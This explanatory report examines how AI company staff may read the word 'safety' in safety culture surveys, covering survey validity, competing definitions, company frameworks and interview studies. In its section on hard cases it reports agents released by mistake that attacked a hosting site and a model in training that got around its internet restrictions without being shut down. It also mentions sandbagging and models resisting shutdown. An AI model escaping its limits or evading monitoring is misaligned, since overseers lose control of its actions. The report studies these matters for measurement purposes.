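# How AI lab employees understand "safety" in safety culture surveys

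## What safety culture surveys ask and why the reader's understanding matters

A safety culture survey is a questionnaire that staff fill in about how their organisation handles danger. Safety culture means the shared attitudes and practices that determine how people handle danger in daily work, such as whether they report mistakes and what they sacrifice to meet a deadline. Hospitals, nuclear plants and oil companies have run such surveys for decades. A company that builds advanced AI systems could run one too, but its employees may mean different things by "safety". They may use the word for keeping offensive content out of a chatbot's answers, making a product work reliably, stopping people from using a model to do harm, or preventing a catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Someone who agrees that the company takes safety seriously may have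 any of these in mind, and the results will not show which.

Most questions in such surveys take the form of a statement with which the respondent agrees or disagrees. Survey researchers call one statement together with its answer scale an item. Three invented items, which come from no real questionnaire, show the usual style:

- **Item A:** "Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time."
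- **Item B:** "I feel free to raise safety concerns."
- **Item C:** "Leadership treats safety as a priority."

### From answers to a score

A typical scale has five options, which the analyst scores from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". An employee who answers 4 to Item A, 5 to Item B and 3 to Item C gets an average of 4, and the team's score is the average across its members. Some analysts instead report the percentage of people who chose 4 or 5. Where a statement describes something bad ("People here hide their mistakes"), analysts reverse the values before calculating the score.

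This procedure doesn't record what respondents thought the words meant. Suppose ten employees answer Item A. Six think of the filters that block offensive output, know that the company held the last launch until the filters were ready, and choose 4. Four think of tests for dangerous behaviour in the model, know that the company went ahead with the same launch before the tests were finished, and choose 2. The average is 3.2. If the company then hires ten more people who work on filters and also choose 4, the average rises to 3.6, even though nobody has handled a launch any differently.

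Managers could use such a number to find teams in difficulty or to follow one team from year to year. Outside auditors could use it as evidence about the whole company, and if the company published its results, journalists and job applicants would draw conclusions too. A manager who follows one team can accept some vagueness as long as the team's understanding of the words doesn't change, but an auditor who compares two companies needs clearer wording, because staff at one may have answered about filters and staff at the other about catastrophe. Sireci and Benítez (2023) point out in *Evidence for Test Validation* that evidence may support using a test for one purpose but not for another.

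### Five sources of evidence

Their guide follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the reference work on testing that three American professional associations in education and psychology (AERA, APA and NCME) have published jointly since 1966. The current edition, from 2014, is free to download from their *Open Access files*. The *Standards* define validity as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Some scholars prefer a narrower definition, in which validity concerns only whether a test measures what it is intended to measure, not how its scores are used. Under either definition, researchers who survey safety culture have to establish what respondents took "safety" to mean.

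The Standards distinguish five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. The Standards were written for tests, but researchers also apply them to attitude questionnaires.

Evidence from test content comes mostly from experts, who compare the items with a description of the construct, the attribute the survey is meant to measure (here, safety culture). Sireci and Benítez report that reading teachers rated 1,370 items for an adult reading test in Massachusetts on how well each measured its objective. About 73% reached the researchers' cut-off, and the researchers marked the rest for revision or removal. A panel that reviewed Items A to C this way would probably notice that none of them covers what happens after somebody raises a concern. But because the panel knows what "safety" is meant to mean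 in the survey, it is a poor guide to how a salesperson understands the word.

Internal structure is how answers to different items relate to one another. If people who agree with Item A also tend to agree with Items B and C, the analyst has some grounds for combining the three into one score. Relations to other variables are how survey scores compare with outside measures that should rise and fall with the construct. Among 178 students who took both the Massachusetts tests and a high school equivalency exam, scores in the same subject correlated at 0.73 for reading and 0.67 for mathematics, while correlations across subjects were between 0.45 and 0.50. This is the desired pattern, because a reading test should agree more closely with another reading test than with a mathematics test. Consequences are the effects of using the scores. For instance, if a company ties bonuses to Item C, managers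 may soon coach their teams on how to answer it.

Response process evidence concerns what respondents think between reading an item and choosing an answer. Sireci and Benítez illustrate it with a quality-of-life scale on which Spanish and Dutch respondents rated the importance of family. The answers differed unexpectedly between the countries, so interviewers asked people whom they had thought of. The Spanish word *familia* includes the extended family, and Spanish respondents had counted relatives well beyond their household, while the Dutch word *gezin* covers only the nuclear family. The researchers concluded that the two sets of answers could not be compared. Such differences can also arise within one language. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, describe a study of a family support scale in which the researchers had assumed that people living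 alone and people living with others answered by the same mental process. Interviews with the two groups did not support this assumption.

Ercikan and Pellegrino, in *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments*, say that response process evidence cannot replace the other four sources of evidence, and they cannot replace it. Their example is a test whose tasks agree closely with one another although no evidence shows that the tasks make people think in the intended way. Such a test has good statistics, but the interpretation of its scores is unsupported. This could easily happen at an AI company. If nearly everyone on the staff took "safety" to mean a product free of bugs, their answers to Items A, B and C would correlate well and an expert panel would have approved the wording, but the score would still describe quality control.

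But researchers rarely collect this evidence. Padilla and Benítez cite a review of published validity papers in which only 1.8% examined response processes. Their own search found 63 papers, most of them on health questionnaires, published after the 1999 edition of the Standards first listed response processes as a separate source of evidence. They attribute the neglect partly to habit and partly to the Standards, which give little practical advice on collecting the evidence. They call the evidence critical in certain cases, such as when someone claims that no differences in how groups answer come from factors unrelated to the construct. Anyone who ranks teams or companies by safety culture score makes this claim, usually without stating it.

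### Answering Item A, step by step

Survey methodologists commonly divide answering a question into four steps: comprehension, recall, judgement and the choice of a response. Much can happen at each step when, for example, a software engineer at an AI company reaches Item A halfway through a long questionnaire.

She first has to understand the statement. The meaning she gives "safety" is her reading of the item, and the meaning that the survey's authors wrote down in advance as correct is the intended reading. She has to interpret other words too. "Launch" may or may not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. A team that shortens a test may or may not have "sacrificed" anything. "Never" could be literal or just emphatic, and the grammar leaves it unclear who would do the sacrificing.

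What she then recalls depends on those choices. If she takes safety to mean content filters, she remembers a meeting at which the product team delayed a release until the filters worked. If she takes it to mean preventing catastrophe, she may remember nothing, because few employees sit in on the relevant decisions, and have to base her answer on rumours, executives' speeches and the company's reputation.

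Next she weighs the launches she remembers. Perhaps five went well and one went out after a shortened test. If she reads "never" literally, that one exception is enough for her to disagree, but a colleague with the same memories might agree because five of the six went well.

Last, she has to fit "mostly, as far as I know" into one of five options. She could choose "agree" or the midpoint, which some people use for a mixed opinion and others for no opinion. She may also wonder whether her manager can trace the answer back to her.

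A misreading in the first step carries through the later steps undetected. Even if the engineer searches her memory carefully and judges fairly, she will have accurately answered a different question. *The Science of Asking Questions*, a review of work on survey questions, reports that research in this tradition has concentrated on how people understand questions and how they retrieve or construct answers.

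The four steps are a working model, and little research shows directly that people go through them in order. Tourangeau, whose own work in the 1980s helped to establish the model, finds in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018) that it still generates useful research but that two other accounts supplement it. One concerns motivation. A tired or indifferent respondent takes shortcuts at every step and settles for a passable answer, which on Items A to C will often be agreement, the favourable response to all three. The other treats a survey as a kind of conversation, in which respondents work out what the questioner wants to know. An employee who gets Item A from the department that handles abusive content could reasonably conclude that the question is about abusive content, while the same words from a team that studies catastrophic risk would suggest a different topic.

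### Too much, or too little

When respondents read a survey item differently than its designers intended, the item mismeasures the construct in one of two ways. It may capture matters outside the construct, which specialists call construct-irrelevant variance, or it may miss part of the construct, which they call construct underrepresentation.

Suppose a company runs a survey to learn how it handles catastrophic risk. An engineer might disagree with Item A because the last release crashed on older phones, which would lower the score for an unrelated reason. Similarly, an employee might agree with Item B because they feel free to raise concerns about harassment or a blocked fire exit. Omissions are harder to notice. If everyone who answers Item C thinks of offensive chatbot output, the survey doesn't measure leadership's attitude to catastrophic risk, and nothing in the answers looks odd.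 Even if readers understand "safety" as intended, Item A misses some risks because it mentions only launches. An AI system can do harm inside the company that built it, before any launch or without one.

Which failure has occurred depends on what the survey's designers meant to measure. If they wanted a broad picture that included filters, reliability and misuse, the phone complaint belongs in the score, and the answer from the specialist who considers only catastrophe is incomplete. The intended reading therefore has to be written down before anyone can say that a respondent misread an item. The two failures also need different repairs, since tighter wording can keep irrelevant material out, but capturing what is missing requires more items or a broader one.

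### Without an accident record

In older hazardous industries, a misread survey item has some chance of being detected. If a hospital chain scores well on safety culture while its rate of surgical errors rises, somebody will eventually ask what the survey measured. Comparing survey scores with accident rates is far from a perfect check, because major accidents are rare and staff do not report all the minor ones, but it provides what the Standards call evidence from relations to other variables.

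There is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. They add that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that made this gradual improvement possible. A favourable survey score therefore cannot be checked against a count of past catastrophes, and waiting for catastrophes to happen is not an acceptable way to test a questionnaire.

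AI companies have plenty of smaller failures to count, such as outages, data leaks and cases of misuse. These counts help an analyst judge reliability and misuse, but they help much less in judging whether a company would keep control of a system that pursued goals of its own. A strong correlation between Item A and the number of outages might even be a bad sign, because it would suggest that staff had been thinking of outages when they answered. Without the best outside check, the analyst has to rely more on finding out directly what respondents understood.

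### Staff surveys in safety frameworks and audit proposals

AI developers have so far promised little in this area. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which set out how developers will manage catastrophic risk, against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored 10% or lower on the criterion for risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic received 50% for compulsory periodic training in information security.

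xAI also received 50%, and its framework is the one that mentions a staff survey. The commitment is tentative, and its subject is employees' views and projections of important developments in AI, which makes it closer to a forecasting exercise than to a measurement of culture. Commitments on speaking up are firmer, at least at the top of the table. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90% there, Anthropic for an anonymous channel through which staff can report breaches of its policy and for a promised rule against retaliation. Item B is about the attitude that such channels depend on, and a company can have the channel without the attitude. All these scores rate written commitments as they stood when the researchers read them. Companies revise the documents, and some may survey their staff without mentioning it there.

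*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies as well as individual models, with non-public access that includes staff interviews. It classes safety culture with governance as a slow-changing element that auditors should assess in depth from time to time, while software continuously monitors things that change faster. Boards and executives would see the full reports, as would regulators in some cases, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors who added a staff survey to the interviews would have to decide which risks its items were about. The risks that the paper wants audited range from misuse and unintended model behaviour to information security and addiction to AI, and an employee who read only the word "safety" could think of any of them.

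## The different things "safety" can mean inside an AI company

Staff at an AI company may give "safety" four meanings, which differ in where the danger comes from. The source could be the text and images a model produces, a fault in the product, the person using it, or the model itself.

### The four readings

Safety can mean content moderation, which is keeping offensive, illegal or harmful content out of a model's output. Staff who do this work write rules about what the model may produce, remove hateful material from its training data, train it to refuse certain requests, and filter what users type and what the model returns. This meaning is probably common among trust and safety teams, which enforce a product's rules of use, and support staff who handle complaints about what the chatbot wrote. Any output that breaks the rules counts as a failure, even if nobody acts on it.

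In the reliability sense, safety means that the product works correctly, without hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bugs or data leaks. Engineers work towards it by testing each release, watching for outages and controlling access to customers' data. Product and infrastructure teams are most likely to use the word this way, along with salespeople whose customers ask whether the assistant is safe to use with patients or investors. A chatbot that invents a refund policy or shows a customer somebody else's files is unsafe in this sense, even if nobody meant any harm.

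In the misuse sense, safety means stopping people from using a model to do harm. The employees most likely to have this meaning in mind are testers who measure how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, investigators who look for accounts that run scams, and engineers who try to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions. They count it as a failure when a model gives meaningful help to someone with bad intentions, but not when it tells a crude joke, even if the joke got past its filters.

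On the misalignment reading, safety means preventing catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument. As AI systems get better at acting for long periods without supervision, their goals may come into conflict with human welfare, partly because gathering resources is useful for almost any goal. Researchers who work on the problem look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors, study the computations inside models, and test whether a model behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is watching. OpenAI once had a "superalignment" team, which Fortune (2024) described as responsible for finding ways to control systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Jan Leike, one of its two heads, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken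 a backseat to shiny products". A colleague in content moderation might have disagreed, because their filters shipped with every one of those products.

The size of the harm doesn't distinguish these meanings of "safety". Misuse ranges from a fake invoice to an engineered epidemic, so an employee who takes "safety" to mean preventing misuse may be thinking of a catastrophe. A company that surveys how it handles "catastrophic risk" therefore has to make clear that the term covers all of one meaning and part of another.

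This section infers what each team means by "safety" from its daily work. But people also change jobs, read the news and hold opinions about work that isn't theirs, so an engineer on the billing system may well think first of AI systems that escape control. Only evidence from staff can show how common each meaning is.

### Security, ethics and freedom to speak

A hurried respondent can also confuse "safety" with related terms, of which security is the closest. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by intent, defining AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm and AI security as its resilience against deliberate attack. It illustrates the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a short value computed from the message, which lets Bob check whether noise on the line has garbled the text. The checksum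 doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect her change, Alice needs to attach a code that depends on a secret key.

Under these definitions, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure because hackers can take it over, and a medical system can be secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased. The definitions also exclude much misuse from safety. When an attacker tricks a chatbot into bypassing its filters and writing malicious code, Lin and colleagues call it a security problem. They acknowledge that others define safety more broadly, and cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition includes preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes". An engineer with a background in computer security could thus answer Item C without considering weapons or fraud, while a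 colleague thinks mainly of those. Security also covers protecting the company's property, such as the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who has just taken compulsory training on phishing emails may have that in mind.

Ethics and fairness cover harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and the loss of livelihoods. They overlap with content moderation where the harm is an offensive output. But a model that screens loan applications and rejects one ethnic group more often than another with the same finances produces no text that a filter could catch, and it may be working exactly as its engineers designed it. Employees are probably less likely to call this a safety problem if their company has separate ethics and safety teams, because they are used to treating the two as different things.

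Psychological safety means that people can speak up without being penalised. It describes relations between colleagues rather than AI. Item B ("I feel free to raise safety concerns") involves both ideas, since "feel free" refers to psychological safety and "safety concerns" refers to the topic being raised. A respondent who skims it may answer whether the team is a comfortable place to disagree. That is useful to know, but a team can be friendly and open about everything except safety concerns that would delay its launch.

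### How three companies divide the risks

AI companies use "safety" both narrowly and broadly, so their documents don't settle what the word means. The narrow use is in their safety frameworks, which cover only severe risks. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed others for further study, including nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and the ability to undermine safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion, which the first edition had tracked, and said it would address that risk through other policies.

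The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also gave misalignment its own heading, covering models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set formal thresholds for only two kinds of capability, helping with weapons of mass destruction and automating AI research, and kept cyber operations under review without a threshold. It addressed misalignment through the research threshold. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic committed to making the case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

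Google DeepMind's severe-risk framework covered a model's ability to manipulate people, but OpenAI's did not. Employees who knew their own company's framework well could therefore give correct but conflicting accounts of what "safety" meant there. Survey writers should work from the edition of the framework that is current when staff take the survey.

None of the three frameworks covers a racist joke or an invented refund policy, but the companies treat such things as safety issues elsewhere. A system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model, usually has a much wider scope. In the GPT-5 card, from August 2025, OpenAI reported tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception and bias, along with results for its Preparedness categories. That one document covers all four meanings of safety, as well as fairness. An employee who learned the word "safety" from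 system cards will understand it more broadly than one who learned it from a framework.

### The dispute over the definition

Scholars disagree about which of these uses is right. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a simple definition, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked. But they distinguish the concept people believe they are using (which philosophers call the manifest concept) from the one that determines how they apply the word (the operative concept). They argue that in practice the field often treats safety as preventing catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of engineering, and marginalizes work on bias, misinformation and privacy.

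Their evidence comes from definitions, mission statements and research papers. The Wikipedia article on AI safety, for instance, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. This shows how the field describes itself in writing, but it is weak evidence of what a software tester or an account manager at an AI company understands by safety. The distinction between the two concepts still helps survey designers predict that staff asked to define safety will give the broad, respectable answer, even if they had something narrower in mind when they answered Item A.

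One argument for the broad definition is that it explains what unites the field. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, and a definition that separates the two hides this common cause. Another argument is that researchers and funders would probably prevent more harm if they had to choose projects by how much harm each would prevent, whatever its type. Proponents of the broad definition also worry that a definition limited to future catastrophes would let companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of the products they sell today. They conclude, among other things, that AI labs should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

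Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar position by counting papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up citations from 11 influential papers, and screened about 2,800 results down to 383. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models go wrong because their data is messy or unusual. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. By this count, most academic safety research is closest to the reliability reading, which is also the reading of an engineer who thinks of crashes and wrong answers when a survey mentions safety.

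The way the papers were counted favours that result to some extent. The search terms included "robust" and its variants, which would bring in many papers on noisy data, although the reviewers dropped those that gave no safety motivation. They acknowledge leaving out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. Apart from the count, they also argue that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers who come to the subject from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and gives people who doubt the existential predictions a reason to resist safety measures in general. They do not want work on existential risk to stop.

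There is a good case for keeping a separate term for catastrophic risk. Nobody can count on learning from a catastrophe afterwards, so preventing one calls for habits that fixing offensive outputs or software faults does not, such as holding back a system that has not yet done anything wrong. If "safety" covers all of these, a company can easily present better filters as progress on safety as a whole. Staff who have watched colleagues treat a mildly rude chatbot as a safety emergency may also stop listening when someone uses the same word for a danger to millions of people.

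Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risk would get less attention under their definition. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if work on it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. This is a reasonable answer about how to divide research money, but it doesn't help much with a questionnaire. If a survey asks one question about safety in general, a careful filter team can make up for a careless decision about a dangerous model. Someone can accept that all these harms belong to one field and still want to measure them separately, as a hospital does with infections and surgical errors.

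### Four hard cases

Some events fit more than one reading, so knowing which event an employee had in mind doesn't always reveal what they meant by safety.

| Case | Fits directly | May also fit |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug | Reliability | Content moderation, if the rules forbid dangerous medical advice |
| A jailbreak yields instructions for a weapon | Misuse and content moderation | Security |
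| A model produces a racist output | Content moderation | Fairness; misuse, if the user wanted it to harass somebody |
| An agent leaves its test environment | Misalignment and reliability | Security |

A model that gives the wrong dose is mainly a product that doesn't work. Lin and colleagues use a similar example, incorrect medical advice caused by gaps in the training data, to illustrate a safety failure that involves no attacker. A moderator would first ask whether the company prohibits giving doses at all, in which case the correct figure would also break the rule. The error would count as misalignment only if the model had the right figure and gave the wrong one in pursuit of its own goal, which nobody could tell from the text.

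People with different ideas of safety would judge the same jailbreak differently. For a moderator, the model has failed as soon as the forbidden instructions appear. Someone who works on misuse wants to know whether the instructions are accurate and whether they help the user more than a library would. If the instructions are nonsense, the moderator still has a failure to report, but the person who works on misuse may not.

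Racist output is the easiest of the four to classify, since most people would put it under content moderation. A fairness specialist would care less about a single racist sentence than about whether the model treats groups differently across thousands of ordinary answers.

The fourth case has happened. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) describes two incidents at OpenAI. In the first, the company mistakenly let loose a group of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs), which went on to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the second, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically as it should have. In the second incident, an alignment researcher would see a system acting outside the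 limits its developers had set, a possible early sign of the catastrophe that the misalignment reading is about. An infrastructure engineer would see a shut-off that didn't work. Both would be right, and they could easily give the same answer to Item A. A follow-up question therefore has to establish both which event the respondent has in mind and why they think it counts as a safety failure.

### Two critics of the same culture

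David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there and published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, the most capable of their time. He probably had more practice than most employees in explaining what the company meant by safety.

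He mainly criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He told NPR, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots but that agents which take actions in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. His model is a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster because other checks will catch the mistake. In the essay he asks AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other industries. As far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft in the air or nuclear reactors from melting down. He also argues that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need new science to make sure that these systems behave well when nobody is looking.

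Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the essay at length on his site, thezvi, and agrees that OpenAI's safety culture is broken. He writes that Robinson wants a culture of "robust prosaic safety", the sort of discipline that prevents ordinary accidents. Mowshowitz says this would be a great improvement but would not be enough for systems more intelligent than people. He also rejects Robinson's claim that the need is new, and says companies should have prepared for future systems all along.

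Mowshowitz describes Robinson as "not even that worried about existential risk", with concerns that are "mundane". Robinson's own statements are harder to classify. He told WBOI's listeners that loss of control worries him most, although he thinks it is still some way off, and that developers may end up having to rely on a system wanting to do the right thing. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him saying that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that he was sceptical about catastrophic risk when he joined OpenAI in 2023 but came to believe he couldn't rule it out. So both men take "safety" to include misalignment, but they differ over how much of the problem the methods of aviation and nuclear power can solve, and over whether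 companies were careful enough before 2026.

If a survey asked Robinson and Mowshowitz to rate Item A for OpenAI, both would presumably disagree with it and give the same score. If OpenAI then hired a hundred engineers from airlines and power stations and added several independent checks to every launch, Robinson might well raise his score, at least for the systems that exist today. Mowshowitz would probably not change his.

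Other responses to the essay show the same difficulty with the term "iterative deployment". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee who proposed the company-wide audits of AI developers, wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that it had been a massive success. Brundage then observed that people mean very different things by it, and said he had no regrets if it meant getting some real-world experience. He objected only to its use as an excuse for sloppiness. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, accepted the core of Robinson's criticism, that the professional practices of safety engineering aren't well enough established in AI. Mowshowitz sees the divide inside Anthropic too. He rates its safety culture well above its rivals', but reports that some staff there believe all the problems are prosaic and that operational excellence will be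 enough to deal with them. This is one observer's impression from conversations, though he has no obvious reason to invent it.

OpenAI's reply leaves unclear which sense of safety is at issue. A spokesperson said the company is making sure that its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training. These measures concern both the reliability of the controls and the behaviour of the models. Robinson's criticism was about attitudes, in particular the confidence that the company can solve problems as they arise, and a company could improve its monitoring and still have that confidence.

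### Writing down the intended reading

Survey designers should write a note stating an item's intended reading before they test it on anyone, because once they have heard from respondents, they can too easily persuade themselves that they meant whatever people understood. A general definition isn't enough, because people can agree that safety means "preventing harm from AI" and still apply the word differently. The note has to say which reading or readings count, what the item's other important words cover, and how to treat borderline events. A simple check is to give the note and the four hard cases to two colleagues who didn't help write it and see whether they sort the cases the same way.

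Suppose the company wants to measure how it handles the danger from misaligned systems, and nothing else. Its notes might read as follows.

- **Item A** ("Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time"): "Safety" means preventing catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. "Launch" includes the first use of a model by the company's own staff. "Sacrificed" means that somebody skipped, shortened or overruled a planned test or safeguard against this danger in order to keep to a date. "Never" is literal, so one known case is reason to disagree. Delays and shortcuts that concern content filters, crashes or fraud are irrelevant. An agent's escape from a test environment is relevant if managers pressed on with a launch before anyone had dealt with the cause.
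- **Item B** ("I feel free to raise safety concerns"): The concerns are about the same danger, including concerns about another team's work. "Free" means that the respondent expects no damage to their pay, prospects or standing with colleagues. Freedom to complain about harassment, working hours or offensive outputs is irrelevant. Respondents who have never had such a concern should answer according to what they think would happen if they did.
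- **Item C** ("Leadership treats safety as a priority"): "Leadership" means the executives who decide what the company trains and releases, and excludes the respondent's own manager. "Priority" means that they accept delay or lost revenue to reduce the danger of misaligned systems. Spending on moderation, security or product quality is irrelevant, as are speeches that no decision has followed.

A company that prefers Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition would write different notes, and one part would be harder to write. It would have to count all four readings as safety, and probably fairness too, and decide how an employee should answer Item A if, in the same month, the company delayed a launch to fix its filters and cut short its tests for dangerous behaviour.

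## What studies show about how AI workers understand the word

A team's daily work is a clue to what its members mean by "safety", but only the members can confirm it. The most direct way to ask them is a cognitive interview, in which a respondent answers a survey question and then explains how they understood it and reached their answer. Nobody appears to have published cognitive interviews with staff at the companies that build frontier models, though a company may have held some without publishing the results.

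Other evidence is related but less direct. One group of researchers asked developers outside the frontier companies what "AI safety" meant to them. Others surveyed AI experts about their fears or knowledge. Journalists and campaigners have reached staff at frontier companies, but not to find out how they interpret survey questions.

### Developers who build on other people's models

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on pre-trained models, which are models that someone else trained and that developers adapt or add to a product. The researchers recruited 13 of them by contacting 667 Hugging Face users and the other five through their own professional networks. The analysis excludes two people who gave no useful answers. Of the remaining 16, only two worked on systems whose failure could kill people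 or cause serious damage.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers left "AI safety" undefined and began with a broad question: "What are your considerations regarding AI safety, and what are your perspectives on it?" They quote three of the replies in the paper and put an analysis of all 16 in an online package.

Participant P4, who works on language software at a large organisation, described a project that checks whether a model gives "the safe answer". P4 considered an answer unsafe if it breaks local law or gives serious offence, which is the content moderation reading. P18, from a medium-sized organisation, took the reliability reading, thinking of privacy, hallucinations and whether documents support what the model says. P18 explained this by saying, "My work mainly focuses around privacy and hallucination". P14, from a small organisation, listed four dangers: attacks such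 as jailbreaks and data theft, critical bugs in code copied from a model, racist output, and hallucination.

P4 and P18 support the guess that people take the meaning of the word from their own work. P14's list is harder to handle in a survey because it covers three readings at once. To answer Item A ("Safety is never sacrificed to get a launch out on time"), P14 would have to pick one of the four dangers or average them, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer which P14 had done. P7, who worked on an application for a bank, talked about "whether the storage method is safe" for both the data and the model, and "safe" here seems to mean secure.

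Over the whole hour, 13 of the 16 participants mentioned harmful, biased or inappropriate output. Eight mentioned data leaks, eight unreliable models, six irresponsible or unintended use, and five malicious use. The remaining concerns were about training data and how companies store it. None of the listed concerns was about systems that pursue goals of their own.

### What the interviewers steered away from

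These developers do sometimes think of misalignment. When participants raised harms that the researchers considered indirect, such as carbon emissions or a superintelligence that replaces humans, the interviewers brought them back to concrete technical failures. Gao and colleagues do not report how many participants raised superintelligence, and the list of concerns does not show how common it was. A survey designer would find that number the most useful.

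The exclusion carried over into the rest of the study. To check that they had interviewed enough people, the researchers tracked new kinds of concern and found none after the thirteenth interview, but this check would miss a subject that the interviewers cut short. They based the survey questions on the interview themes, so respondents could not rate the danger of losing control of an AI system. They also sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, into the same categories. They argue that basing all three sources of data on the same themes kept the meaning of "AI failure" valid across them. It did keep the meaning consistent, but that doesn't show that the interviews captured everything participants meant by safety.

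The paper's account of the word also changed between versions. In the first, the researchers explained that they asked participants about their concerns during development, rather than defining "AI safety", because the term was abstract. In a later version, which has "AI failures" in the title, they write that participants "consistently interpreted" the term as meaning concrete engineering failures, and that the new wording follows "the participants' lead". But the interviewers also influenced the answers. They organised the conversation around the stages of building a product, from choosing a model to maintaining it, which invites answers about engineering, and they redirected participants who went off topic.

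The steering was reasonable because the researchers wanted to know how developers deal with failures. P4, P14 and P18 gave their answers at the start of the interview, in reply to the broad question, so those answers are still useful. They show that a developer can hear "AI safety" and think first of offensive output, leaks or hallucinations, but not how many would have gone on to mention misalignment if the interviewer had let them.

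In the survey that followed, Gao and colleagues replaced the term with specific failures, reasoning that respondents would then have no abstract concept to interpret. One question was how important it is to reduce the risk of end-users using the software irresponsibly. They recruited IT workers through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and kept 86 after removing those who lacked relevant experience, gave doubtful descriptions of their projects or failed attention checks. The specific wording makes the ratings easier to compare, but the survey therefore provides no evidence about how the respondents understand "safety".

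Comparing the ratings with the interviews shows how much the form of a question matters, since what people think of when they hear a word can differ from what they would tick on a list. Harmful output was the concern that most interview participants raised, but survey respondents rated it second-lowest in importance of the eight concerns, at 4.24 out of 5. They rated the content of fine-tuning data (the extra data a developer uses to adapt a model) highest, at 4.56, though only seven of the 16 interview participants had mentioned it. The scores are all high and the two samples differ, so the order may not mean much.

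### Experts, jargon and catastrophe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety research and their views on catastrophe. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were AI safety researchers. These percentages don't give whole numbers of people out of 111, but they do out of 86, which would mean 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme as Field.

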